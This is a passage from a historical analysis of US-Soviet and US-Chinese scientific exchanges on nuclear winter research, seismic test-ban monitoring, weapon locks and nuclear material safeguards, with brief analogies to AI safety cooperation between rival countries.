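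The National Research Council considers a 1988 Moscow press conference the most direct result of the American academy's stand on human rights. There the president of the Soviet Academy became the first Soviet official to admit publicly that the country's human rights record was unsatisfactory and that many scientists had suffered. By then the government was letting thousands of people emigrate each year and allowing much more open criticism, so the American pressure may have added little. The admission also came three years after the suspension ended, when the two academies were talking regularly again.

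Gorbachev was refusing to cut nuclear weapons unless Reagan kept his missile defence programme within the 1972 treaty. Sakharov argued in public that the programme would never have much military value, so Gorbachev should go ahead with the cuts. Two weeks later the Soviet leadership adopted the same position, according to Physics Today's *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*. The timing does not prove that Sakharov persuaded them, but it is stronger evidence of a scientist's influence than anything in the Pugwash record. Yet the Soviet government had kept him away from foreign colleagues for nearly seven years.

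## Nuclear winter and test monitoring, 1983-1988

In 1983 Vladimir Aleksandrov, a Soviet climate scientist who had spent Christmas 1980 with a colleague's family in Oregon, began using computer models to calculate how a nuclear war would affect the climate. In 1986 American seismologists set up instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, helped to start both projects. Both dealt directly with the nuclear danger, whereas in most exchanges any spread of safety norms was a side effect of research on something else.

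### Aleksandrov and the American supercomputers

Aleksandrov's trips had as much to do with computers as with climate. According to the CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), his superiors moved him from the physics of hot gases to climatology in 1976, and his new work grew out of Soviet interest in fast American computers. In 1978 they sent him to the United States to study circulation models, which simulate how air and heat move around the planet, and to adapt one for slower Soviet computers. Revkin's magazine investigation, *The Curious Case of Vladimir Alexandrov* (1986), gives a more scientific reason for his climate work. Nikita Moiseyev, deputy director of the Academy's computing centre, wanted to model the whole living environment and chose Aleksandrov to build the climate part. Both accounts may be true, since a model that size needed a fast computer.

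By Revkin's account, his American hosts gave him less access as time went on:

| Visit | What Aleksandrov could use |
|---|---|
| 1978, seven months at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado | More than 120 hours on the centre's supercomputers, with staff supervising him |
| 1980, six months at Oregon State University | He sent programs to Colorado, where staff ran them and returned the results |
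| Later short visits, including to the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory | An ordinary computer no more powerful than his own in Moscow |
| January 1985, his last visit | His visa barred "direct or indirect access to supercomputers" |

The CIA implied that he also used a supercomputer in 1982. But Revkin interviewed the people who worked with him and is probably right that he last used one in 1980.

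The CIA reported that one run of his model took 40 hours on his Moscow computer, and that he expected it to take about eight minutes on a Cray-1, an American supercomputer. Revkin's figures are 48 hours and six minutes. At those rates, the 120 hours he was given on the Cray were equivalent to running his Moscow computer nonstop for four to six and a half years.

A supercomputer can also help design a bomb or break a code, and Pentagon officials feared he had used it for such work. Staff in Colorado thought this impossible because they had watched him run a primitive climate model. More than twenty American colleagues told Revkin they had no evidence that he had done anything illegal or covert. They liked him, which may have biased their answers. But the FBI, the CIA and the Pentagon had been questioning them about him for years, and the CIA's 1984 assessment does not mention any misuse of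 the machine.

A State Department official told Revkin that the 1985 visa condition was meant to keep track of Aleksandrov, whose expertise worried people. On that visit he reportedly boasted that he could get onto a supercomputer anyway. Two scientists told Revkin that someone in Moscow tried to log on to Livermore's Cray by telephone in February, after Aleksandrov had left, and that the State Department then decided never to let him back. They had heard about the call from a government source, but nobody at the laboratory could confirm it. Around this time, the Pentagon moved to keep all visiting Soviet-bloc scientists off supercomputers.

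An AI safety researcher from a rival country who needs scarce computing power poses much the same problem, because the chips used to test a model for dangerous abilities can also train a better one. The 1980 arrangement is a useful precedent because staff who run a visitor's programs can inspect them first, and the visitor loses little except convenience. The host can also withdraw computing time, but cannot recover software that a visitor has taken home.

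### What he took home and what he added

Aleksandrov took home two versions of an American circulation model, which the Soviet weather service had tried and failed to get. *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986* (Goure, 1986), a study for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, describes the model Aleksandrov used as relatively obsolete. It dated from 1971 and divided the lower atmosphere into two layers, with blocks of 12 degrees of latitude by 15 of longitude. The CIA thought his models could help Soviet science and practical fields such as agriculture, and that he had become skilled at adapting complex models to different computers. Getting the models was a real gain by the counterfactual test, since Soviet climate specialists had not managed to get them without him, but the CIA named no weapon that benefited.

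The nuclear winter theory held that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and chill the ground for months. The first full American study, by Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues, used a one-dimensional model that represented changes with height but averaged conditions across the planet. Aleksandrov attended a closed review of the study in Massachusetts in April 1983. By August, he and a colleague, Georgiy Stenchikov, had simulated similar smoke in their three-dimensional model and printed the results in English. The CIA thought this work would normally have taken years in the Soviet Union, and credited the speed to Velikhov, who found the resources, and to the American software.

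The two Soviet modellers were the first to test the nuclear winter theory in three dimensions. Their simulations let ocean temperatures change, unlike the early American ones. In 1984 the modellers also let the wind move the smoke, and Goure acknowledged that this was ahead of similar American work.

Aleksandrov and Stenchikov also made a serious mistake with the smoke's optical depth, a measure of how much light it blocks. At a depth of τ, the share of overhead sunlight that passes straight through is e^(−τ). The American figure counted both absorbed and scattered light, and some scattered light still reaches the ground. They treated all of it as absorbed, which made their smoke about three times too dark. They used a depth of 7, which lets through about 0.1 per cent of the light. In 1985 Stenchikov and an East German colleague, P. Carl, corrected this to 2.2, which lets through about 11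 per cent.

In the corrected runs, average cooling over northern land in the first 20 days fell from 15°C to 8–10°C, and temperatures recovered in 50 to 70 days instead of about a year. Stenchikov and Carl had also changed where the smoke started and how fast rain removed it, so the correction explained only part of the difference. Parts of North America and Siberia still cooled by 20 to 40°C, easily enough to ruin a harvest.

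Soviet spokesmen said their scientists had independently confirmed the American findings. The CIA and Goure were right to reject this claim, because the Soviet team had used American smoke estimates in an American model. il manifesto's *Vladimir Aleksandrov's inconvenient climate predictions*, an article on research by the historian Giulia Rispoli, compares the discrediting of Aleksandrov's findings with attacks on climate science today. The comparison is only partly fair, since his critics had found a real error.

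### How Soviet leaders used the research

Velikhov said he had personally briefed the foreign minister, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff on nuclear winter. This is a documented route from an exchange visitor's work to the top of a government, though it depends on Velikhov's word. The Pugwash record contains no such route. In December 1984 the CIA nevertheless expected no change in Soviet nuclear forces as a result. Goure found that Soviet military and civil defence publications ignored nuclear winter.

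The Soviet government used nuclear winter research more abroad than at home. Aleksandrov spoke in Congress, at the Vatican and at conferences around the world, while Soviet newspapers gave the subject much less space. Soviet scientists admitted in private that their results were too severe, then repeated them in public. Moiseyev and Velikhov kept quoting the old temperatures even after the correction. The Soviet side also supplied no data from its atmospheric nuclear tests when asked, though the data might have improved everyone's estimates.

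Both American assessments came from agencies with a stake in nuclear weapons, and Goure tended to read even the correction as a way of protecting the computing centre's credibility. But the correction may also show that criticism from foreign colleagues worked. An American scientist in Colorado told Revkin that he and his colleagues had been "working [Aleksandrov] over pretty hard in private" and that Aleksandrov was beginning to moderate his claims. At a meeting in Moscow in August 1984, the climatologist Mikhail Budyko said in front of American visitors that his countrymen needed independent methods. Scientific standards were influencing the Soviet modellers but had little effect on what the government told the world.

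Research on a danger can also interest people who want to know how much of it they can risk. In January 1985 a Soviet scientist told Americans that military representatives at one institute wanted to model smaller nuclear wars, to see whether these might damage the climate only regionally. The CIA thought that a Soviet government worried about nuclear winter might develop more accurate weapons with smaller warheads, or choose targets that would burn less.

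The best evidence that the research influenced policy is a 2000 interview in which Mikhail Gorbachev said that American and Russian work on nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. The CIA's forecast does not refute this, because the agency made it three months before he took power. But he was explaining his own motives years later, and he had many other reasons to want fewer nuclear weapons.

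### Madrid, March 1985

On 29 March 1985 Aleksandrov flew to Spain to address a conference of local governments that had declared themselves nuclear-free. Soviet officials met him at Madrid airport and took him to their embassy for about half an hour. He came out and began drinking heavily, which his American friends had never known him to do. After giving a brief, dull speech in Córdoba, he went back to Madrid on 31 March with two drivers from the city government. He asked to go to the airport, but they had orders to take him to the embassy.

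One of the organisers, who had spoken to the drivers, first told Revkin's magazine that Aleksandrov had tried to get out of the moving car and had run from the embassy until an official caught him. She later said he had walked away and let the official persuade him to return. Workers at a nearby hotel said he went out about eleven that night. The last reported sighting was at the bingo hall next door, where staff turned him away.

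The embassy asked the Spanish police about Aleksandrov informally the next day, but made no formal request until July, after the story had reached the Western press. On 3 April FBI agents asked an American colleague whether Aleksandrov might defect. His friends doubted he would, because he was devoted to his daughter and his sick wife. Revkin also considered whether Soviet agents had murdered him, whether he had been the victim of an ordinary crime, and whether he had suffered a breakdown, but found no proof of any of them.

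His American contacts may have added to the pressure on him. On 1 March the Pentagon had published a report in which it mocked his model and said Soviet scientists admitted in private that they were exaggerating. Nobody knows whether the report had anything to do with his disappearance. But when a host government publishes what visitors say in confidence, it puts them at risk at home and gives later visitors a reason to say less.

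### How a seismometer tells a test from an earthquake

The 1963 test ban treaty did not cover underground tests, because the Soviet Union would not accept as many inspections on its territory as the United States demanded. Whether a ban on underground tests could work therefore depended on how well instruments could detect them from outside the country.

An explosion pushes the rock outward in all directions at once. In most earthquakes, two blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault. The difference shows in the waves:

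| What seismologists compare | Underground nuclear test | Earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Within a kilometre or two of the surface | Often many kilometres down |
| First movement of the ground | Away from the source at every station | Away from it at some stations, towards it at others |
| Sideways (shear) waves | Weak compared with the first, compressing waves | Strong |
| Slow waves along the surface | Weak for the size of the event | Strong |

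Seismic stations thousands of kilometres away are usually enough to monitor large explosions. The surface waves from a small explosion disappear into the background noise, so seismologists have to rely on rapid vibrations instead. Because rock absorbs these over long distances, the instruments have to be nearby. A country might also muffle a test by setting it off in a large cavity, or hide it among mining blasts.

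A separate dispute concerned size. The two governments had agreed in 1974 to test nothing above 150 kilotons, and American officials accused Moscow of going over. Seismologists estimate the size from the magnitude, roughly as

magnitude = a + 0.8 × log₁₀(size in kilotons)

where a depends on the local rock. The hard, cold rock under the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan carries waves better than the rock under Nevada. Suppose that makes a higher by 0.4 at the Soviet site. An analyst who used the Nevada value would then overestimate the size by a factor of 10^(0.4/0.8), or about 3.2, and a legal test of 50 kilotons would look like an illegal one of about 160.

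### American instruments in Kazakhstan

In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. Reagan's government refused, arguing in part that it could not verify a ban. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, set out to remove that objection. On 28 May 1986 its chairman and Velikhov signed an agreement in Moscow to set up three American monitoring stations around Semipalatinsk and three Soviet ones around the Nevada test site. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) gives a second aim, improving estimates of the tests' size.

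Berger, Brune, Bodin and colleagues (1987) report in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* that a team from three American universities set up the first seismic station on 9 July, only six weeks after the signing. Pairs of Americans took turns working at the stations with staff of the Soviet Institute of Physics of the Earth.

Earth scientists in the two countries already knew how to work together. Amramina (2021), in *A Common Language of the Earth*, traces their projects under the 1972 environmental agreement, which covered earthquake prediction and the climate research that had brought Aleksandrov to America. She credits the productive projects to mid-level scientists who learned each other's languages and put up with hard field conditions. Her evidence comes disproportionately from people with good memories of the work, and Americans were much more willing to talk to her than Russians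 were. Still, the scientists' experience of joint fieldwork helps explain how the NRDC recruited a team so quickly.

Both governments limited what the project could do. The American stations stood outside the test site, within 125 miles of it. At first there were no tests to record because the Soviet Union had stopped testing, and the teams measured earthquakes, background noise and how well the region's rock carried seismic waves. After Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, the teams had to switch off their instruments during tests. That September, they and their Soviet colleagues set off three large chemical explosions to see how sensitive the stations were. The project thus showed that the method could work, but it verified only one nuclear test, the Soviet explosion in an official joint experiment in September 1988 (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018, *The Soviet-American project to monitor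 underground nuclear tests*).

Soviet seismologists had a harder time. Their stations were to stand on non-government land in Nevada, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC San Diego Seismologists*, so they needed visas but not permission to enter the test site. The US government, which issued the visas, was still testing and did not want a ban. In early 1987 Berger and colleagues still described the American half of the network as a future project. Velikhov had foreseen this and urged the Americans to start in Kazakhstan without waiting for equal treatment. Strict reciprocity would have delayed the project by many months.

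The project had its clearest effect in Washington. On 8 August 1986 Congressman Edward Markey showed the first recording from Kazakhstan in the House of Representatives, which then voted to halt American tests above one kiloton for a year if Moscow kept to its own halt. Von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025) say in *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race* that the project revived support in Congress for a full ban. The recording clearly gave the ban's supporters a good argument, though it is harder to know how many votes it changed. The measure did not become law, and American tests continued until 1992.

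### The official experiment of 1988

In the Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet specialists finally worked at the Nevada test site, as guests of the American government, and measured a nuclear explosion there on 17 August 1988. The United States measured one at the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

This was larger than the NRDC project and used a different main technique. The Americans buried a cable beside the bomb. As the shock wave spread, it crushed the cable from the end, and the speed of the crushing gave the size of the explosion. This method can check whether a declared test is under 150 kilotons, but it cannot detect a secret one, because somebody has to bury the cable first. It suited a government that wanted to keep testing under the 1974 limit, whereas the NRDC's seismometers in Kazakhstan were meant to show that a test ban could work.

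The official experiment grew out of formal talks on testing that began in November 1987. Reagan had already invited Soviet experts to Nevada to examine the cable method in March 1986, two months before the NRDC signed its agreement, but Moscow did not take up the offer. The scientists may have made it easier for Soviet officials to accept Americans near Semipalatinsk, but the sequence of events does not show that the experiment depended on them. It is clearer that the experiment helped the governments agree in 1990 on how to verify the limit in the 1974 treaty, which then came into force.

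### Had Gorbachev already decided?

Sceptics argue that Gorbachev had already chosen openness and used the scientists to advertise it. One of the American seismologists told the Los Angeles Times before leaving that he strongly suspected Moscow of having "reasons other than just scientific". The dates give the sceptics a good deal of support:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1985 | Gorbachev stops Soviet tests |
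| October 1985 | Velikhov tells the American physicist Frank von Hippel that Moscow would allow foreign seismometers around its test site |
| January 1986 | Gorbachev says publicly that he will accept inspection on site where necessary |
| May-July 1986 | The NRDC signs its agreement and American seismologists start work |
| September 1986 | The Soviet Union agrees in Stockholm to inspections of military exercises |
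| December 1987 | The treaty on medium-range missiles provides for extensive inspections |

Gorbachev had accepted inspection in principle before any American instrument reached Kazakhstan. The monitoring stations were not inspections in any case, because the Americans were not free to go wherever they suspected a violation.

He had apparently not settled the details. Von Hippel and colleagues report strong opposition in the Politburo to opening the Soviet site while the American one stayed closed. A Soviet decision document from that summer directed the Foreign Ministry to inform Washington that the government supported the scientists' agreement, and put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet side. Neither the argument nor the formal approval would have been necessary after the signing if everything had been arranged beforehand. By moving quickly, the seismologists probably made it harder for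 opponents to stop the plan. The account is a tribute written after Velikhov's death, and three of its four authors took part in these events, so they may have exaggerated the resistance.

The scientists most likely contributed by turning Gorbachev's general willingness into working monitoring stations sooner than the two governments would have. They could do this because Velikhov had known Gorbachev for years and had travelled with him to London in 1984. Velikhov had briefed the previous leadership on nuclear winter with no visible effect. Two years later, Gorbachev was looking for ways to show that the Soviet Union had changed, and American scientists could be in Kazakhstan within weeks.

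## Sharing nuclear safeguards with Moscow and Beijing

The seismologists in Kazakhstan could measure a nuclear explosion without knowing anything about the bomb. Helping a rival keep its nuclear weapons safe is more delicate, because an American trying to prevent an accident may have to ask how a Soviet or Chinese warhead works, and may reveal how American ones do. The United States nevertheless offered Moscow such help in the 1960s and again in the 1990s, and offered some to Beijing more cautiously.

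### A lock inside the bomb

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, says it should stop enemies, terrorists, rogue American troops and American allies. Allies were the original reason for the locks. By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons with NATO forces in Europe, sometimes with very few Americans on hand to prevent the weapons' use. That year a congressional committee asked two weapons scientists, Harold Agnew and John Foster, to look into locks, according to a hearing record published by the National Security Archive.

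President Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to the allies until there were plans to fit them with locks. He then used the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) to order locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who later argued in Moscow against missile defences, had set out the options for him.

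The idea takes a minute to explain. The designer puts a switch in the weapon's arming circuit, and only the right code closes it. The lock should also allow few attempts, because a thief with unlimited tries would eventually find the code. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so a thief who gets ten tries before the weapon disables itself has one chance in 100,000 of guessing it.

The engineering is much harder, because a thief with time and tools can ignore the keypad and try to wire around the switch. The lock has to sit so deep in the weapon that nobody can bypass it without wrecking something essential. Bellovin quotes a designer who wanted bypassing it to be about as hard as "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end". An American explaining how to build such a lock would have to describe how a weapon arms and fires, and might also reveal how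 to defeat the American locks.

### What the Soviet Union learned about the locks

American officials shared the idea of the locks with Moscow but not the engineering. In December 1962, six months after Kennedy's order, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a speech at an arms control symposium at the University of Michigan. He needed no agreement with Moscow to give the speech, and Soviet officials could read it. American scientists also discussed the locks with Soviet colleagues through private contacts formed around the Pugwash conferences.

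In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war. Each promised to maintain and improve its own safeguards against unauthorised use as it thought necessary, but neither had to show them to the other.

By the 1970s, according to Western specialists, Soviet strategic missiles had coded locks to stop a crew from launching on its own. Whether the Americans caused this change is much less clear. Soviet leaders had always been wary of their own officers, and for years had used special units to keep warheads away from the troops who would fire them. That method became impractical once missiles had to stand ready with their warheads attached, and a lock was an obvious substitute. The evidence for American influence comes mostly from Americans, who knew what they had sent but not what Soviet designers did with it.

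By the counterfactual test, the Americans risked little, because a country that already has nuclear weapons does not learn how to build better ones from hearing that another country has put locks on its own.

### Guarding Russian nuclear material

When the Soviet Union broke up, Russia inherited hundreds of tonnes of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Soviet security had relied on armed guards, closed cities and fear of the KGB, and records of the material were poor. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, who worked at a plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about a kilogram and a half of highly enriched uranium, in amounts small enough to pass as normal production losses. Accurate measurements might have exposed the thefts, which a better fence would not have stopped.

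Russian and American weapons scientists had already met during the official test monitoring experiment of 1988. In February 1992 the heads of the two main Russian weapons laboratories visited Los Alamos and Livermore, and the American directors soon visited them in the closed cities of Sarov and Snezhinsk. They began with joint physics. From 1994 the US Department of Energy let its laboratories work directly with Russian institutes on protecting nuclear material, under a larger American programme that helped former Soviet states secure their weapons. The Americans and Russians installed several kinds of equipment:

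| Equipment | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Fences, cameras and alarms | Slowing an intruder and alerting the guards |
| Radiation detectors at exits | Catching a worker who carries material out |
| Gamma-ray and neutron instruments | Measuring the uranium or plutonium in a container without opening it |
| Tamper-revealing seals | Showing whether anyone has opened a container since the last check |
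| Computerised accounts | Comparing what a store should hold with what the instruments find |

The Americans had to share skills in person as well as supply equipment. An instrument calibrated on American samples may give wrong readings for Russian material of another shape or in another container, so people who knew the instruments had to work with people who knew the material. The Russians also kept Americans out of the most sensitive buildings, so Russian staff had to learn to do the work there alone. Security also depended on staff habits. In 2001, auditors from the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, reported finding the gate to one Russian storage site open and unattended. By then the new systems covered about a third of the roughly 600 tonnes of nuclear material that the Department of Energy considered at risk.

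A separate exchange on warhead safety and security ran from 1994 to 2005. The two sides agreed on security rules beforehand and shared procedures and general techniques while keeping their designs secret.

In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) credits the American programmes with helping Russia avoid a nuclear security nightmare. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and helped to start the exchanges with both Russia and China, so he has a stake in their reputation. Nobody can count how many thefts the programmes prevented, but an inspector can check whether a detector works and whether the staff use it. No comparable check was possible for most of the other benefits that supporters of exchanges claimed.

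### Los Alamos and China's weapons scientists

The Chinese contacts began with a friendship between Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, and Ray Nix. They had worked in the same Copenhagen research group in 1964, before Nix joined Los Alamos. Yang came to Los Alamos with a Chinese delegation in 1978 and spent the next sixteen years introducing the laboratory to China's weapons designers. He had close ties to the Chinese bomb programme, though few people in either country knew this until after he died in 2022.

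According to Hecker, Yang arranged for Agnew, who directed Los Alamos until 1979, to visit the Lop Nur test site in the early 1980s, before any other Westerner had seen it. Agnew walked through the tunnels and took home rock samples for American specialists, who needed to know how seismic waves traveled through the ground there. His hosts asked him for help with PALs, the locks he had studied for Congress twenty years earlier.

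Agnew passed the request to Washington and supported it, but the Department of Energy refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow such help. American secrecy law was a firmer obstacle than the treaty, which forbids its members to transfer nuclear weapons or to help countries without them to make them. China had been testing its own since 1964, so the treaty was a weak reason to refuse.

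In June 1990 five Americans saw Lop Nur and several other weapons sites. Three of them were associated with intelligence analysis, and Hecker thinks the Chinese knew it. When Chinese weapons officials toured the three American weapons laboratories in February 1994, they asked to see the Nevada test site in return. The Department of Energy refused, so this time the United States received better access than it gave.

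China's civilian scientists learned to account for nuclear material more slowly. After China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984, American laboratories began training its specialists in safeguards, the measurements and records that show whether anyone has diverted nuclear material. By July 1994, five Chinese scientists had completed long stays at the Los Alamos or Brookhaven laboratories. Their leader, Sun Zuxun, had earlier spent a year at the Los Alamos accelerator. Hecker writes that this group became the foundation of China's safeguards system, which China first applied to two nuclear power plants.

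This is one of the better examples of exchange visitors bringing a safety norm home, but the norm took a long time to change laboratory practice. When Hecker toured Sun's own institute in Beijing in March 1994, a decade after the training began, he found its safety and security practices "lax or non-existent". He saw them improve dramatically over about forty later visits.

That October Hecker took four colleagues to Mianyang, in Sichuan, home of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. He and his colleagues had already concluded that the safety of the Chinese warheads depended on careful handling. The weapons apparently lacked one-point safety, a design property that prevents a significant nuclear yield if the conventional explosive goes off by accident at any single point. They also seemed to lack insensitive explosives, which are much harder to set off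 with a fire or a blow. Hecker recommended that the two countries start with basic science, sustainable development, control of nuclear materials and weapons safety.

The State Department approved a much narrower programme on nonproliferation and safeguards. Officials from six agencies supervised it because most of Washington was worried about espionage and possible Chinese links to weapons programmes in Pakistan and North Korea. Joint workshops began in 1996. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week at Sun's old institute showing Chinese officials how to combine instruments, records and physical barriers into one system. The civilian institutes gained from this, but Los Alamos lost its close ties with the weapons designers.

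American scientists were also talking to the designers about arms control. *Controlled Exchanges* (Wang 2019) describes a meeting in Beijing in May 1988 between Wolfgang Panofsky, an American physicist who was advising China on a particle collider, and a group of Chinese scientists, some of whom worked on nuclear weapons. The presidents of the American and Chinese academies of sciences had arranged the meeting, and Panofsky did not know who was likely to come until he reached Beijing. Several of the leading Chinese participants had studied in the United States in the 1940s. Wang suggests that the dialogue may have helped convince the Chinese government to join the nonproliferation treaty in 1992 and sign the nuclear test ban in 1996. Its influence on the test ban decision is doubtful. A senior Chinese weapons scientist told Hecker in 1994 that China would certainly sign the ban, but only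 after a few more tests, so the weapons programme seems to have set the timetable.

### The Cox report and Wen Ho Lee

In 1995 a Chinese informant gave the CIA in Taiwan evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, the warhead on an American submarine missile, and some information about six other American warheads. Investigators at the Department of Energy suspected a leak from the weapons laboratories. In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to examine whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. The committee soon looked into the warheads as well. It completed its report in January 1999 and published part of it that May. It concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads and could use it in its next missiles.

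On 6 March 1999 the New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos. Two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist at the laboratory. Prosecutors charged him in December with moving large amounts of restricted weapons data to a computer that others could easily reach. They never charged him with giving anything to China, but they persuaded a judge that he was dangerous enough to hold in solitary confinement without bail. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him and released him. The newspaper then admitted that its coverage had not met its own standards. Hecker, who ran Los Alamos during most of the period when Lee copied the files, thinks "mishandling" understates how serious Lee's security violations were.

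Two groups of specialists criticised the Cox report on different points. A group at Stanford University found that it contained some important factual errors and unwarranted conclusions, and that readers could not tell how much China had learned from spying and how much from open sources. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, reporting to the head of the CIA, confirmed that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage. The panel thought this information had probably helped Chinese designers focus on the most promising approaches, but that they had more likely used it to inform their own designs than to copy American ones. It saw no effect yet on the weapons China had deployed.

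The loss was real, but nobody traced it to the official exchanges. The Jeremiah panel asked the government to separately assess contacts between the laboratories, and noted their possible value for weapons safety and nonproliferation.

Hecker writes that the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos remain unproven. This is fair to Wen Ho Lee but leaves out Peter Lee, another physicist, who pleaded guilty in 1997 to passing classified information to Chinese scientists on a 1985 trip to China, while he worked at Los Alamos. The information concerned laser fusion, and the government later declassified much of it. The disclosure came a decade before the safeguards programme, but it was capability leakage through a scientific visit, which critics of the exchanges had long struggled to document.

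Hecker also describes learning for which no one could be prosecuted. He argues that the Chinese visitors cared more about how Americans ran a weapons laboratory than about any particular weapon, because facts about a design soon go out of date. They saw laboratories built on basic research and close ties to universities. Scientists who returned from American institutions brought back the habit of checking computer codes against experiments. The academy at Mianyang has since rebuilt itself along similar lines, with a staff of 23,000 and its own graduate school.

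He offers this in answer to the view that China simply stole its weapons. But it is also an example of capability leakage, and screening could hardly have prevented it because no one had to share secrets. Most of it was also available at American universities and in published papers, so closing Los Alamos to Chinese visitors would probably have made little difference.

### What ended in 1999

After the Cox report, the Chinese government cut off contact with the American nuclear laboratories for several years, and American agencies and Congress also discouraged it. In late 2003 Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, wrote to propose resuming contact. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's weapons research, wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Brooks could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not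 to "beneficial", because too many officials believed the Cox report.

Qian also refused to compromise. Chinese colleagues told Hecker that the Chinese public had believed the report too, and that even relatives of the country's weapons pioneers now thought the pioneers had copied the Americans. Weapons scientists from the two countries never resumed the direct exchange.

The United States lost one of its few sources of information about China's weapons programme, along with early discussions about warhead safety and how to verify a test ban. China lost less, because its weapons scientists had been working with Russian ones since 1992. Hecker's review of open Russian sources suggests that the scientists concentrated on weapons physics and gave little attention to guarding nuclear material. In 1993, for example, a Russian team went to Mianyang to calibrate sensors for high-pressure experiments.

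Civilian cooperation recovered, and before the 2008 Olympics American and Chinese specialists improved the protection of radioactive material at 11 facilities. In 2016 the two countries opened a training centre for nuclear security near Beijing. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme with Chinese nuclear experts that ran from 2014 to 2020 and dealt largely with terrorism. According to NTI (2026), an American non-profit, official engagement on nuclear security has since stopped again. NTI helped run a track two dialogue at the training centre in July 2026.

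Hecker believes that all this work made every Chinese nuclear site more secure. That is uncertain, because he also says that the Americans lost their direct contact, so he does not know how much of the work the weapons complex adopted.

### Ding's theory, tested on these cases

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, asked in "Keep your enemies safer" why the United States has helped some rivals to secure their nuclear weapons and turned others away. His answer depends on the technology, and runs roughly like this:

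1. If a safety technology is simple, a general description is enough. One government can pass it on from a distance, as McNaughton did in his speech.
2. If it is complex, the other side also needs tacit knowledge, so experts from the two countries have to work closely together.
3. Close work could expose secrets on both sides. It therefore depends on experts who already know and trust each other well enough to help without giving away too much.

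Political will is then not sufficient. Two governments may both want a transfer and still fail if their scientists are strangers. The cases mostly fit:

| Case | What the rival needed | Ties between experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, coded locks, from 1962 | The idea | Occasional meetings | Idea delivered; effect on Soviet practice unproven |
| Russia, guarding material, from 1994 | Equipment and know-how | Visits and joint physics from 1992 | Installed at many sites |
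| China, civilian safeguards, from 1984 | Equipment and know-how | Long research stays | Slow but lasting |
| China, coded locks, early 1980s | Engineering help | A few personal contacts | Washington refused |
| China, warhead safety, 1994-99 | Engineering help | Visits since 1978 | Washington kept it off the agenda |

The last case fits the theory poorly. By 1994, Los Alamos had known Chinese scientists for sixteen years and Russian weapons scientists for about six, yet the Russians got far more help. Ding could reply that short visits do not create the trust that daily work does. That is probably true, but the State Department's limits kept the weapons scientists from working together daily. Experts needed trust to make use of government permission, but their trust also depended partly on that permission.

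Two other differences between Russia and China seem at least as important. Washington feared that a collapsing Russia would lose control of its nuclear material. Hecker expected to find similar turmoil in China, but did not. The Soviet Union had also conducted 715 nuclear tests, compared with 1,054 by the United States and about 45 by China, so American officials could worry less about teaching Russian designers something useful. Ding's theory is therefore better at explaining why a transfer works once governments allow it than why they allow it.

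RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the PAL case to argue that experts should build contacts before governments need them, while discussing only subjects, such as incident reporting, that reveal little about the technology.

### Can a safer arsenal be easier to use?

Some people object to this kind of help altogether, because a government that trusts its safeguards may take risks it would otherwise avoid. The first locks are good evidence for this objection. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy had held weapons back from the NATO allies because he doubted that anyone could control them. The plan for locks allowed the deployments to go ahead, and by the late 1960s the United States had about 7,000 nuclear weapons in Europe. Each weapon was harder to misuse, but many more of them were close to a possible war.

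For decades China kept a small arsenal and was thought to store most of its warheads apart from its missiles, a different way of preventing unauthorised use. With reliable locks and safer explosives, China could more comfortably mount the warheads and keep the missiles ready to fire.

The Chinese tests of the 1990s also show how hard it is to separate safety from military strength. During the October 1994 visit, Hecker's hosts told him that they needed a few more tests to make their weapons safer, but not that they were carrying one out that same week. According to research by Hui Zhang of Harvard, which Hecker cites, that test demonstrated principles for a more advanced generation of warheads, which later allowed China to put several on one missile. Another test, in July 1996, demonstrated insensitive explosives. An American who had helped with these safer explosives might well have helped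 with the advanced warheads too.

But refusing to help China did not keep its arsenal small or simple. China now has perhaps 600 warheads, and Hecker's team suspected in 1994 that Russia had already helped China with locks. A lock also adds a step before firing, which can make a weapon less useful to a commander under attack.

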